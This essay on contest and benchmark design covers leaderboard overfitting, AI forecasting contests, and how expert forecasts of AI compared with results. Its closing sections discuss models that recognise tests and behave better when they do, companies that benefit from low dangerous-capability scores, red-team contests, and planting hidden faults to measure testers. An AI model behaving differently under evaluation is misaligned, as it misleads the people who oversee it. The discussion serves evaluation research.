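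The team therefore learns almost nothing from small, random changes. With a one-point margin, it can see at most about 100 improvements, however many entries it submits. On an ordinary leaderboard with k entries and n test questions, the error that an attacker can create is proportional to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(kn)/n. On a test of 1,000 questions, increasing the number of entries from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10 and the Ladder's limit by only about 1.1.

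They also tried a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, running it on the 1,785 usable entries that 200 teams had submitted to a Kaggle contest about the quality of photographs. The rankings barely changed, and in the final top ten only sixth and eighth place swapped. Since there had been little overfitting in that contest, the trial shows mainly that the Ladder does not distort a ranking that was already sound. The evidence that it stops an attack comes from the simulation, where its error stayed within the range that luck would produce.

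A team can get around the Ladder by opening many accounts, as Baidu did to evade ImageNet's limit, although Blum and Hardt describe a stricter version that applies the rule to each place in the ranking instead of each team. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can still allow severe overfitting when the test is small, which is when organisers need it most. The margin also hides real improvements too small to pass it, and small improvements were all that teams made in the last year of the Netflix Prize.

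### Overfitting in real contests

The theory describes what a determined attacker could do rather than what entrants usually do. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for overfitting in 120 Kaggle contests. Like Netflix, Kaggle splits its hidden answers into two parts. Entrants see their scores on one part, called public scores, and their private scores on the other part decide the winner. If entrants had overfitted, their public scores would be clearly better than their private ones.

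In 34 of the contests the score was the share of correct answers, and in all but one of these the public and private scores agreed closely. The organisers of the exception confirmed that they had not properly randomised the data split. Two more contests had substantial gaps between public and private scores among the top tenth of entries. One had only 90 examples in its public test. The other had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people, so its test was effectively tiny too.

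In the other contests, the gaps among the top entries were typically less than one percentage point. Many were larger than luck alone would easily explain, so some overfitting probably occurred. It was too small to change anyone's view of how well the methods worked, but it could have affected the order of entries that were almost tied.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic, warning that entrants can easily overfit to a public leaderboard. But it highlights the contests with the largest gaps, which shows that serious overfitting happens but not how often. *MS MARCO* (2021) tested a leaderboard for search programs in a similar way. The program that led on 5,793 public queries would be expected to come third or fourth on a private set. The private set had only 45 queries, so this is weak evidence of overfitting, but it is a good reason not to assume that the top-ranked program is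 the best.

Kaggle's rules may also have led to less overfitting in its contests than on other tests. Entrants know that the private scores decide the prizes, so they gain little by tuning a program to the public leaderboard. Researchers who plan to publish their public score have no such reason to hold back. However, programs also kept nearly the same order in the ImageNet retests, even though the researchers had faced no private test, so private scoring can't be the whole explanation.

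### Why rankings last longer than scores

Moritz Hardt worked on both the Ladder and the Kaggle study. He and Blum suggested that careful researchers protect a test without meaning to. If they use it only to check whether a new program is well ahead of their previous best, and ignore small changes in score, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

Blum and Hardt also noticed that the best programs tend to make the same mistakes. Across repeated random splits of the private data from the photograph contest, the scores of the top 50 entries mostly rose and fell together. This helps explain why a ranking can stay much the same even when the scores change. If a test happens to contain unusually hard questions, every program's score falls, but their order barely changes.

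The size of this effect depends on how often two programs disagree. Luck in the choice of questions typically moves the gap between two closely matched programs by about

√(d ÷ n)

where d is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right and n is again the number of questions. Suppose two programs each get about 80% of 1,000 questions right. Luck moves each score by about 1.3 percentage points. If their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one program will be right on about 32% of the questions, and luck will move the gap between them by about 1.8 points. If they make mostly the same mistakes and d is only 5%, luck will move the gap by only 0.7 points.

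A ranking is therefore most reliable for programs of similar design. In this example, a small variation on the leading program would need to be about 1.4 points ahead to make luck an unlikely explanation, while a program whose mistakes were unrelated to the leader's would need to be about 3.5 points ahead. A test that can rank the variations may be too small to detect a slight improvement from a new kind of method.

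## Frontier AI contests and how experts' forecasts compared with the results

Protein scientists and roboticists seldom wrote down what they expected before a contest. Researchers, professional forecasters and company leaders have recorded far more predictions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, so their forecasts can be compared directly with the results. It is harder to tell whether contests changed the forecasts, because most AI scores don't come from contests.

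### Contests and undated benchmarks

A company can run most AI benchmarks whenever it likes and, unlike an entrant in a scheduled contest, can withhold a bad result. Researchers have used the ARC Prize puzzles both as a benchmark of this kind and in a scheduled contest. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

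In the 2024 contest, entrants' programs ran on hidden puzzles with limited computing power and no internet connection. The best prize-winning entry solved 53.5%, short of the 85% needed for the grand prize. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 87.5% of a separate hidden set, using far more computing power than the contest allowed.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats this jump as a sign that AI progress is unpredictable, because general-purpose models had risen only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. But the programs in the contests had already reached about 20% in 2020, and their best score rose from about a third to more than half during 2024. Someone who followed the contests would have been less surprised that a program could do so well, though still surprised that a general-purpose model did.

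The contest moved to harder puzzles in 2025, and the best entry solved 24%. That December a commercial model passed 50% on the same kind of puzzle. When a contest limits computing, its scores can be well below what programs can achieve without the limit.

### Mathematics and software security

Each year the International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems, each worth seven points, for the world's best school students. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind programs together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into a formal language, and the programs took up to three days to solve some of them. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model and an OpenAI model each scored 35, the cut-off for gold. Both worked from the problems in ordinary language and within the students' time limit.

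One more point in 2024 would have earned gold instead of silver, so the colour of the medal is a poor measure of that year's progress. Working without the translators and the extra days was a bigger advance than moving from silver to gold. Unlike students, companies can choose not to disclose a poor Olympiad result, so the results they announce are probably better than their typical attempts.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had a fixed set of entrants and published everyone's results. In the August 2025 final, programs from seven teams worked without human help to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software. Together they found 54 planted flaws, more than three quarters of the total, and repaired 43. The count of 54 includes any flaw that at least one team found, so it overstates what a single program could do. In the semi-final a year earlier, programs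 had found 37% of the planted flaws. The programs in the final also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which is better evidence that they would be useful outside the contest.

By 2026, the First Proof project was testing AI on research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. In its second batch, the best model got six or seven of ten problems right, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). *Third Batch Benchmark* (First Proof, 2026) describes the next test, held in October 2026. Five systems had one attempt at each of ten problems, and about 30 referees marked the answers without knowing which system had written them.

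This is close to CASP's design, but ten problems is a small sample. A system that can solve 65% of such problems would score from five to eight on about four batches out of five, so a rise of one or two points between batches is weak evidence of progress.

### Forecasting contests

In a forecasting contest nobody can leak the answers, because the events have not happened yet. The forecasting website Metaculus gives forecasting bots and ten professionals the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and hides the professionals' predictions from the bots. It then compares the professionals' combined predictions with those of the ten best bots, using the median to combine predictions on yes-or-no questions.

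| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

These figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). For the first year, the bots did not clearly improve. The professionals' lead over the bots then fell by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, about four times as much as luck in the questions would typically move it. The fall from 1.25 to 0.26 could easily be luck. The professionals have led every season, but their last two leads are too small to show that they are still better.

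The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. Scott Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that two people finished ahead of the best bot in the spring 2026 Cup. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the summer Cup on 20 August, with a person second. But in Metaculus's separate summer comparison, Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

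The two results are compatible. The Cup has about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so the winner has usually been lucky as well as skilful. The strongest professionals also may not have entered. The comparison of teams is better evidence of the general level of skill.

Rankings in the Cup can also mislead because they include entrants who skipped many of the questions. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, in the top 3%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) also ranks it among only those who answered more than three quarters of the questions, where it came 33rd of 54.

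ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark, also shows the best AI systems nearly equal to superforecasters, people chosen for their excellent records at predicting world events. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and an average of 62.8 for ordinary people, on a scale where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time earns 50. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones in 2026, so the comparison depends on an adjustment for difficulty that becomes less reliable every year.

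Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. In *Not So Fast*, the company writes that AI has not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also says Metaculus's professional forecasters have won every season "by a large margin". That fairly describes most seasons up to mid-2025, but not spring 2026.

### Predicting experiments

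Bots have done much worse at predicting scientific results. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, gave AI agents the details of laboratory experiments and asked them to rank the outcomes, for example which of 13 chemical additives would give the highest yield. The researchers drew 100 tasks from recent papers and 16 from unpublished experiments. The agents had up to eight hours per task and could search the web and run simulations, but they were not allowed to look up the results.

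The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0 for a random one. A ranking of four additives that swapped first with second and third with fourth would score 0.6. The best of thirteen set-ups averaged 0.478 on the public tasks. GPT-6 Astra took almost five times as long at its highest effort setting as at its medium one, with no detectable gain in score.

The agents' rankings agreed more closely with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). The agents seem to have shared wrong assumptions, so agreement among several AI systems is weaker evidence than it looks.

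The public scores probably understate what the agents can do with typical experiments, because the designers chose many of the tasks partly for their difficulty, judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's trial scores. CASP's rule of choosing proteins that AlphaFold3 models poorly has the same effect. Tu and colleagues chose the unpublished experiments without using any model's scores, and twelve of the thirteen set-ups did better on them than random guessing. We would learn more about AI's scientific judgment from the test if experienced chemists took it too.

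In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six older models on 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, all six models were right only about half the time, whereas always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

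The models also predicted that the advances would come later than they did, GPT-5.4 by an average of nine and a half months. Some of that error arises because the test dated only advances published by March 2026, which left out those that took longer than expected and had not happened yet. A forecaster who was early about some advances and late about others would therefore still look late.

### Forecasts beside outcomes

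Human forecasts of AI have mostly erred in the same direction. The table includes several kinds of forecasts, so the sizes of their errors can't be compared directly.

| Forecast | Who made it, and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by mid-2022 | Paid forecasters, 2021 | 50.3% |
| 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Gold in July 2025 |
| 8.6% chance of the same | AI specialists, 2022 | Gold in July 2025 |
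| 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Median survey respondent, around the start of 2025 | 40.7% |
| 62% on the security benchmark Cybench by the end of 2025 | The same survey | 82% |
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Benjamin Todd, August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| $90 billion combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters, 2025 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

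The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, collected the Olympiad forecasts. The specialists assigned a gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so by Bayes' rule the result favours the specialists' judgment by that factor. This is only one event, but the specialists were also more accurate on the other AI benchmark questions in the same exercise.

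The most thorough recent review is Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters also expected that AI would not reach 80% reliability on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours until the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

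Todd has an interest in this conclusion, since he argued in 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030 and critics accused him of believing company hype. But he reports that his own forecasts, though higher than most forecasters', were still far too low on both FrontierMath and a programming benchmark. He also notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

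The groups have not always ranked in the same order. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, in a contest about benchmark scores in 2023, forecasters underestimated progress, but AI experts underestimated it even more. In 2016, researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. When Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked these predictions about six years later, the overall picture looked "just right". Experts have therefore not always underestimated AI progress, but the errors became large when progress sped up.

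Superforecasters may have done badly because they habitually favour the status quo. Metaculus tells its own bots to do this because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for forecasting wars and elections, but it produces poor forecasts about a technology that is speeding up.

Not every forecast of AI fell short. The median respondent in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* was almost exactly right about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Several months later, Todd forecast a lower score for a date a year further away. The survey's respondents had an advantage, because o3 had just raised the best published score from 2% to about 25%. Todd says that in 2025 he was unsure whether the recent burst of progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slower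 one before it.

He also blames the way he read percentages. Scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve, so it is better to extend the trend in the odds:

odds = share of problems solved ÷ share not solved

FrontierMath scores rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. The odds of a correct answer rose from 0.02 to 0.69, growing about 30% a month.

| Method of extending the trend | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
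|---|---|
| Add the same number of percentage points each month | About 75% |
| Multiply the odds by 1.3 each month | About 94% |

The actual score reached 94% in September, three months early. The second method's accuracy is partly luck, because the starting score of 2% represents only a handful of problems. But the result shows that a benchmark score can rise from near zero to near the maximum in a year.

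The largest miss concerned open problems. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. He also writes that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given a Millennium Prize solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had not expected AI to saturate FrontierMath so fast, and he had thought that finding new ideas might be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

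Milestones like this one exaggerate the general pattern, because in 2026 we can see every milestone that came early but not those that will come late. Forecasts of a score on a fixed date, such as Todd's for FrontierMath, don't have this problem, but the same speed-up in AI progress caused most of the misses. Ten forecasts that were too low are therefore closer to one mistake than to ten, and they don't show whether today's forecasters will err in the same direction.

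### What experts said when asked again

Repeated surveys show when experts' opinions changed. AI Impacts asked published AI researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, including when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

| Survey | Median date for an even chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
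| 2023 | 2047 |

The median forecast moved by only one year between the first two surveys, even though AlphaFold2's victory at CASP, one of the clearest contest results in AI, came in that period. It moved by 13 years between the second and third surveys, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It makes sense that a program that can answer almost any question would change people's minds about general ability more than one that predicts protein shapes, however well.

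The size of the shift is uncertain because the 2023 survey had about four times as many participants and recruited them from six publication venues instead of two. For example, if 40% of respondents work on language models and expect the milestone in 2040, and the other 60% expect it in 2060, the average is 2052. If language-model researchers make up 70% of the next survey, the average falls to 2046 even if nobody changes their forecast.

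Wording matters even more. The 2023 survey's median forecast for when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, was 2116. Adamczewski (2024) adds in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the published curves depend on how analysts fit and combine the answers. If an expert's answers to two nearly identical questions are decades apart, the expert doesn't have a firm opinion for a contest to change.

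The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to fix the first of these problems with LEAP, a panel that questions the same experts repeatedly. These experts disagree widely. In 2025, the most optimistic quarter gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave it 30% or less.

The panel's results are easy to misreport. Wladawsky-Berger, summarising them in December 2025, wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Panel members had actually estimated what share of the panel would later say that rapid progress had happened. An expert who was certain it would not happen, but expected 23% of the panel to say it had, would also have answered 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after a critic pointed this out.

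### Dated changes of mind

Individual forecasters sometimes explain why they changed their minds, and surveys rarely collect these reasons. In 2025 de Neufville wrote that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. In August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, he wrote that they were close. He cited the contest, but also that AI was solving important open problems in mathematics, because he had doubted whether it could produce new insights at all. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, although he had also published his earlier doubts, which were less convenient for him.

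By the end of 2025, Todd had stopped forecasting the midpoint between the fast trend and the slow one, and had stopped treating benchmark percentages as if they rose in a straight line. He says his forecasts were more accurate after that. His stated reasons concern benchmark trends, and he mentions no contest.

People who had expected rapid progress had to revise their forecasts less. Todd estimates that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of especially rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Revenue, however, grew faster than in the scenario, in which the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

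Contests therefore seem to have changed opinion most about the ability they tested. Bots that did well in forecasting contests helped persuade at least one sceptical forecaster that bots could forecast. Broader forecasts about AI seem to have changed in response to new models and benchmark trends, with contests as one influence among many.

### News that arrives together

Dates are less useful for linking changes in experts' beliefs to particular contests here than they were for protein prediction, where little else happened in the week of the CASP14 results. Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced their Olympiad scores in July 2025. Within three weeks, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and DARPA had announced the winners of its security contest. Todd made his LEAP forecasts in August. By September 2026, AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath and had apparently solved a Millennium Prize Problem, and the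 companies' revenues were far above forecasts.

An expert who changed a forecast that autumn could have been responding to any of these. Many of them also resulted from the same improvement in the underlying models. An expert who treated each as separate evidence would count that improvement several times and revise the forecast too far.

Asking people in advance how they would respond to a result helps separate its effect from that of other news. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years of AI progress would be compressed into two within the next few years, and superforecasters gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. If that rise was from the superforecasters' 8%, they considered such a result about 2.5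 times as likely in a world where the speed-up is coming as in one where it is not. If AI does outperform researchers on such projects, that ratio gives a rough measure of how far the result alone should change their forecasts.

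## Designing recurring evaluations of frontier AI

Hardly any contest organizers have asked experts in advance how a result would change their minds, even though asking costs very little. Most of the other features that make a contest informative cost more.

| Design choice | Finding behind it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New hidden tasks every round | Leaked answers could hardly explain AlphaFold2's success on unpublished proteins | Somebody has to produce the tasks, and some rounds will be harder than others |
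| Scoring by people who don't compete | Recommendation researchers who ran rival methods themselves reported five years of doubtful progress | Good judges can't enter, as happened to Sippl's team at CASP in 2000 |
| Forecasts recorded beforehand | Almost nobody wrote down what they expected of CASP, so AlQuraishi's 2018 post is unusually valuable | Experts' time, and those who answer may not be typical |
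| Publication of every result, including failures | A laboratory that reports only its best attempt can make a worthless method look good | Some companies may refuse to enter |
| Several measures | The Netflix Prize rewarded accurate star ratings, which are not the same as good recommendations | Almost every entrant can claim to have won something |
| Some old tasks kept for later rounds | CASP's proteins vary in difficulty, which makes scores from different rounds hard to compare | Old tasks can leak |

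### Keeping tasks new

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that contests should set the standard for testing generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). They accept that researchers reused older test sets for years with surprisingly little overfitting. But language models are trained on much of the internet, so their training data may include the test itself. Every major language model they tried showed detailed knowledge of the contents of Kaggle's standard test sets.

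They therefore propose treating a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it over the internet to a model. Under that rule, no published test can be both repeatable and trustworthy, and they would give up repeatability. A contest avoids the problem by giving every entrant the same new tasks at the same time.

Contests can use several methods to test entrants on questions whose answers are not already available. In 2023, the CAFA 5 contest asked 1,625 teams to predict what certain proteins do before any laboratory had found out, and the organisers scored the predictions months later. The AI Mathematical Olympiad pays mathematicians to write new problems. The Konwinski Prize freezes entrants' programs for three months, then tests them on software faults reported during that time.

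Hidden answers can still leak through small mistakes. The organisers of one Kaggle contest added artificial alien signals to real radio telescope recordings, but stored the two kinds of data at different numerical precision. The resulting tiny statistical difference was enough to tell them apart. Sculley and colleagues think contests catch such mistakes quickly because so many people are looking for an advantage.

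Nearly all of them work at Kaggle, which Google owns, and Google would be a leading entrant in any frontier contest. Their argument about leaks is strong regardless of who makes it. Their answer to the worry that a deadline shuts out good ideas is less convincing. They say that combining Kaggle entries hardly ever improves on the best one, so contests already get nearly everything they can from the data. But combining entries can't test ideas nobody entered, such as the contact methods missing from CASP in 2012.

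Frontier models also don't fit Kaggle's safest format, in which entrants hand over their programs and Kaggle runs them on computers with no internet connection. The leading companies mostly run their best models on their own machines, so an evaluator must either persuade them to install a model elsewhere or send them the tasks. Under the proposed rule, a task sent to a company can be used in only one round.

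### Deciding beforehand what a score would mean

People can still draw the wrong conclusion from a sound score. To prevent this, Freiesleben and Zezulka use a method from psychological testing, where researchers have long had to justify what they infer from a test. The researcher states the intended conclusion, lists what must be true for it to follow, gathers evidence on each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish five kinds of inference, which the table illustrates with an invented test of hacking ability.

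| Inference | Conclusion from the hacking test | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would solve about the same share of new tasks of this kind | The tasks are numerous, properly sampled and new to the model |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other hacking tests | Results hold up across related tests and other ways of scoring |
| Conceptualization | It is good at hacking | The tasks cover the important parts of hacking, and the score reflects success at them |
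| Predictability | No current system could do better | The entrants were varied, with enough data and the right information |
| Decision | A regulator should allow its release | The rule weighs costs and benefits properly, is fair, and does no wider harm |

Each conclusion needs more support than the one above it. The fourth is easy to overlook. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the best of 160 entries scored 0.23 at predicting hardship, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The low score could mean that lives are unpredictable, that 4,200 families were too few, or that the survey left out something important. Similarly, a model's failure to break into a computer may only show that the testers gave it poor tools.

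Organisers could complete the first two steps before each round and ask experts to record the score they expect, what they believe now, and what they would believe after a low, middling or high score. Asking the same experts again afterwards would show whether they changed their minds as much as they had said they would.

Programs can make forecasts too. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, asked entrants for code that predicts whether an AI system answered a given question correctly. The organisers scored the predictions on responses they had never released. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A program that gives an 80% chance of a right answer scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if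 it is wrong. If such programs become accurate, organisers could use them to drop questions whose results are already predictable.

Publishing more than one score also helps. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) scores each method on twelve tasks, such as forecasting from noisy or scarce data. In one comparison, the method with the best average, 64.5 out of 100, scored 60 when the system's settings moved outside the range the method had learned from. A method with an average of 54.9 scored almost 100 on that task, but below zero, worse than a blank answer, on long-range forecasts from scarce, noisy data. Anyone choosing by the average alone would sometimes pick the wrong method. *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework* (Yermakov, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same twelve scores for earthquake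 data. Organisers should still name a main measure in advance, because a company can usually find one score out of twelve on which it does well.

### How many tasks a round needs

Suppose a test has 100 independent tasks and a model solves half of them. Luck in the choice of tasks moves the score by a typical amount called the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points. A year later, a new model solves 60 of 100 new tasks. Both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. If the two models were equally good, luck would still produce a gap of 10 points or more, in one direction or the other, about 16% of the time. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 24, so the gain is not clear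 evidence of progress.

With 400 tasks in each round, the standard error is 2.5 points for each score and about 3.5 for the difference. A gap of 10 points or more would occur by chance only about one time in 200. Halving the error requires four times as many tasks, which is a lot of work if each task takes an expert days to write.

Repeating the same tasks makes it possible to detect a gain with fewer of them. Part of the luck in comparing scores comes from one set of tasks being harder than another, and repeating the tasks removes that part. Suppose the new model faces the same 100 tasks, solves 15 that the old one failed, and fails 5 that the old one solved. The gain is again 10 points, but only 20 results changed. The standard error is about √(0.20 ÷ 100), or 4.5 points, and luck alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 about 4% of the time.

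| Tasks in each round | Standard error if all are new | If half are repeated | If all are repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 5.9 points | 4.5 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 3.0 points | 2.2 points |

These figures assume that the models disagree on 20% of repeated tasks and that no task has leaked. If the score rises much more on repeated tasks than on new ones, a leak is the likely reason, but a small test will usually miss it. With 50 repeated and 50 new tasks, the gap between the two gains has a standard error of about 12 points, so a leak that raised the score on repeated tasks by 10 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 200 of each, the standard error is about 6 points.

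Running last year's model, unchanged, on this year's tasks would be even better than repeating tasks. CASP's organisers did this with AlphaFold in 2024. The comparison is just as precise, without the danger of leaks. Companies withdraw old models, however, so organisers would need a promise of continued access, or they could use open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Repeated tasks are a useful fallback when the old model is unavailable.

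Real tasks are often less independent than they look. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. Miller, who works at Anthropic, also recommends having a model answer each question several times, because its answers can vary. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question then remove a third of the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds.

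Under similar assumptions, he calculates that about 970 questions are enough to detect a true three-point difference 80% of the time. Detecting smaller differences takes far more questions. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined a published ranking of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions. After allowing for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons, he found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models could have been due to chance. He had only the total scores, and question-by-question results might have shown whether some of those three gaps were real.

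### Models that change between rounds

CASP's two-year interval would be much too long for frontier AI. Even between yearly rounds, a company may replace its model several times, so the published result may describe a system that hardly anyone still uses. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years, and a yearly contest would have recorded only one or two scores during that rise. Quarterly rounds with 400 new tasks each would require 1,600 tasks a year.

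Combining standing benchmarks with occasional blind challenges may be more practical. In *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026) recommend this for programs that simulate materials atom by atom. People other than the developers would maintain the benchmarks, and each benchmark would have a plan for its retirement. The blind challenges would be modelled on CASP. They are expensive, especially if they need new laboratory measurements, but they can show where the benchmark results are misleading.

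Evaluators could test each frontier model on a standing benchmark at release, then hold a blind round once a year. If the two rank the models similarly, people can reasonably rely on the benchmark for another year. If they don't, the organisers should repair or retire the benchmark.

A name like "GPT-6" is also too vague to identify what the evaluators tested. Scores depend on the model's version, the tools it can use and how long it is allowed to work. The Korean news report *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) quotes a technology executive who wants evaluators to record the exact version and surrounding system so that others can check the result.

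### Companies with a stake in the result

CASP's entrants all want high scores, so organisers can rely on them to do their best. A test of dangerous abilities may give a company the opposite incentive, because a low score could spare it restrictions. Its staff would have no reason to look for the instructions or tools that bring out the model's full hacking ability. The evaluators have to do that work themselves, and they need enough time and access to do it well.

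Companies can still train their models to score well on ordinary tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis has acknowledged that training a model for a particular benchmark can raise its score without improving the model, according to 김 (2026), in *독파모 ‘벤치맥싱’ 논란에 AAII 입장…"평가 방법론 지속 업데이트*. A company that runs its own model during a test could also keep the questions or secretly supply a special version of the model. Contracts, surprise retests and comparison with the version customers use would make both harder.

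By September 2026, major AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access. That is only a start, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns. An evaluator who can use a model for a week but can't choose the tasks or publish the result adds little to what the company already says about itself.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested, whereas a program that predicts protein shapes has no way to treat a CASP target differently from any other protein. The signs might be that the company in the test scenario has an implausible name, or that the files contain only the material planted to elicit misbehavior. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will understate how dangerous it is in real use.

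Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of real cases, recognises 90% of tests, and always behaves well whenever it recognises one. It will fail only 0.2% of tests, a tenth of the true rate. Adding more tasks would only make the 0.2% estimate more precise, not bring it closer to the true rate. This can happen without any scheming by the model, for example if training rewarded it for behaving well in situations that look like tests.

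Evaluators can write each task in two versions, one obviously artificial and one as realistic as possible. If the model behaves differently in the two, they know the artificial version is unreliable. If it behaves the same way in both, it may be consistent, or it may have recognised both as tests, so matching behaviour is weaker evidence than a difference. Tasks taken from real use would be harder to recognise, but they raise the same privacy problem that ended Netflix's plans for a second contest. Monitoring models after release avoids artificial tests, but it finds failures only once they can do harm.

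### Contests for safety

Most capability contests measure how well a system can perform. Safety depends partly on how rarely it does something terrible, and a ranking by best score can put the more dangerous system first. For example, model A might complete 95% of its tasks and delete important files in one task out of 200, while model B completes 90% and deletes important files in one out of 20,000. A leaderboard of completed tasks would rank A first, even though it deletes important files 100 times as often.

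Testers also need very many trials to detect rare failures, for the same reason that spectators could learn so little about a driverless car from one clean run. If testers see no failure in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 1,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a model that handles a million requests a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

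A contest can search for failures more efficiently by rewarding people who cause them. Organisers would invite rival teams to attack a model, pay for each new kind of failure, and publish the failures once the model's developer had fixed them. The number of failures found would depend on how hard the teams tried, and a model that few people attacked would look safe, so the organisers would also need to report the teams' hours and attempts.

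The organisers of DARPA's contest for programs that repair software planted flaws, so they knew what share the entrants had missed. Evaluators could improve their tests in the same way, by training a model to have hidden faults and counting how many the testers find. If the testers find 80 of 100 planted faults and 40 that nobody planted, evaluators can roughly estimate that the model has about 50 faults of its own, 10 of them still undiscovered. Natural faults are probably harder to find than planted ones, in which case the true number is higher.

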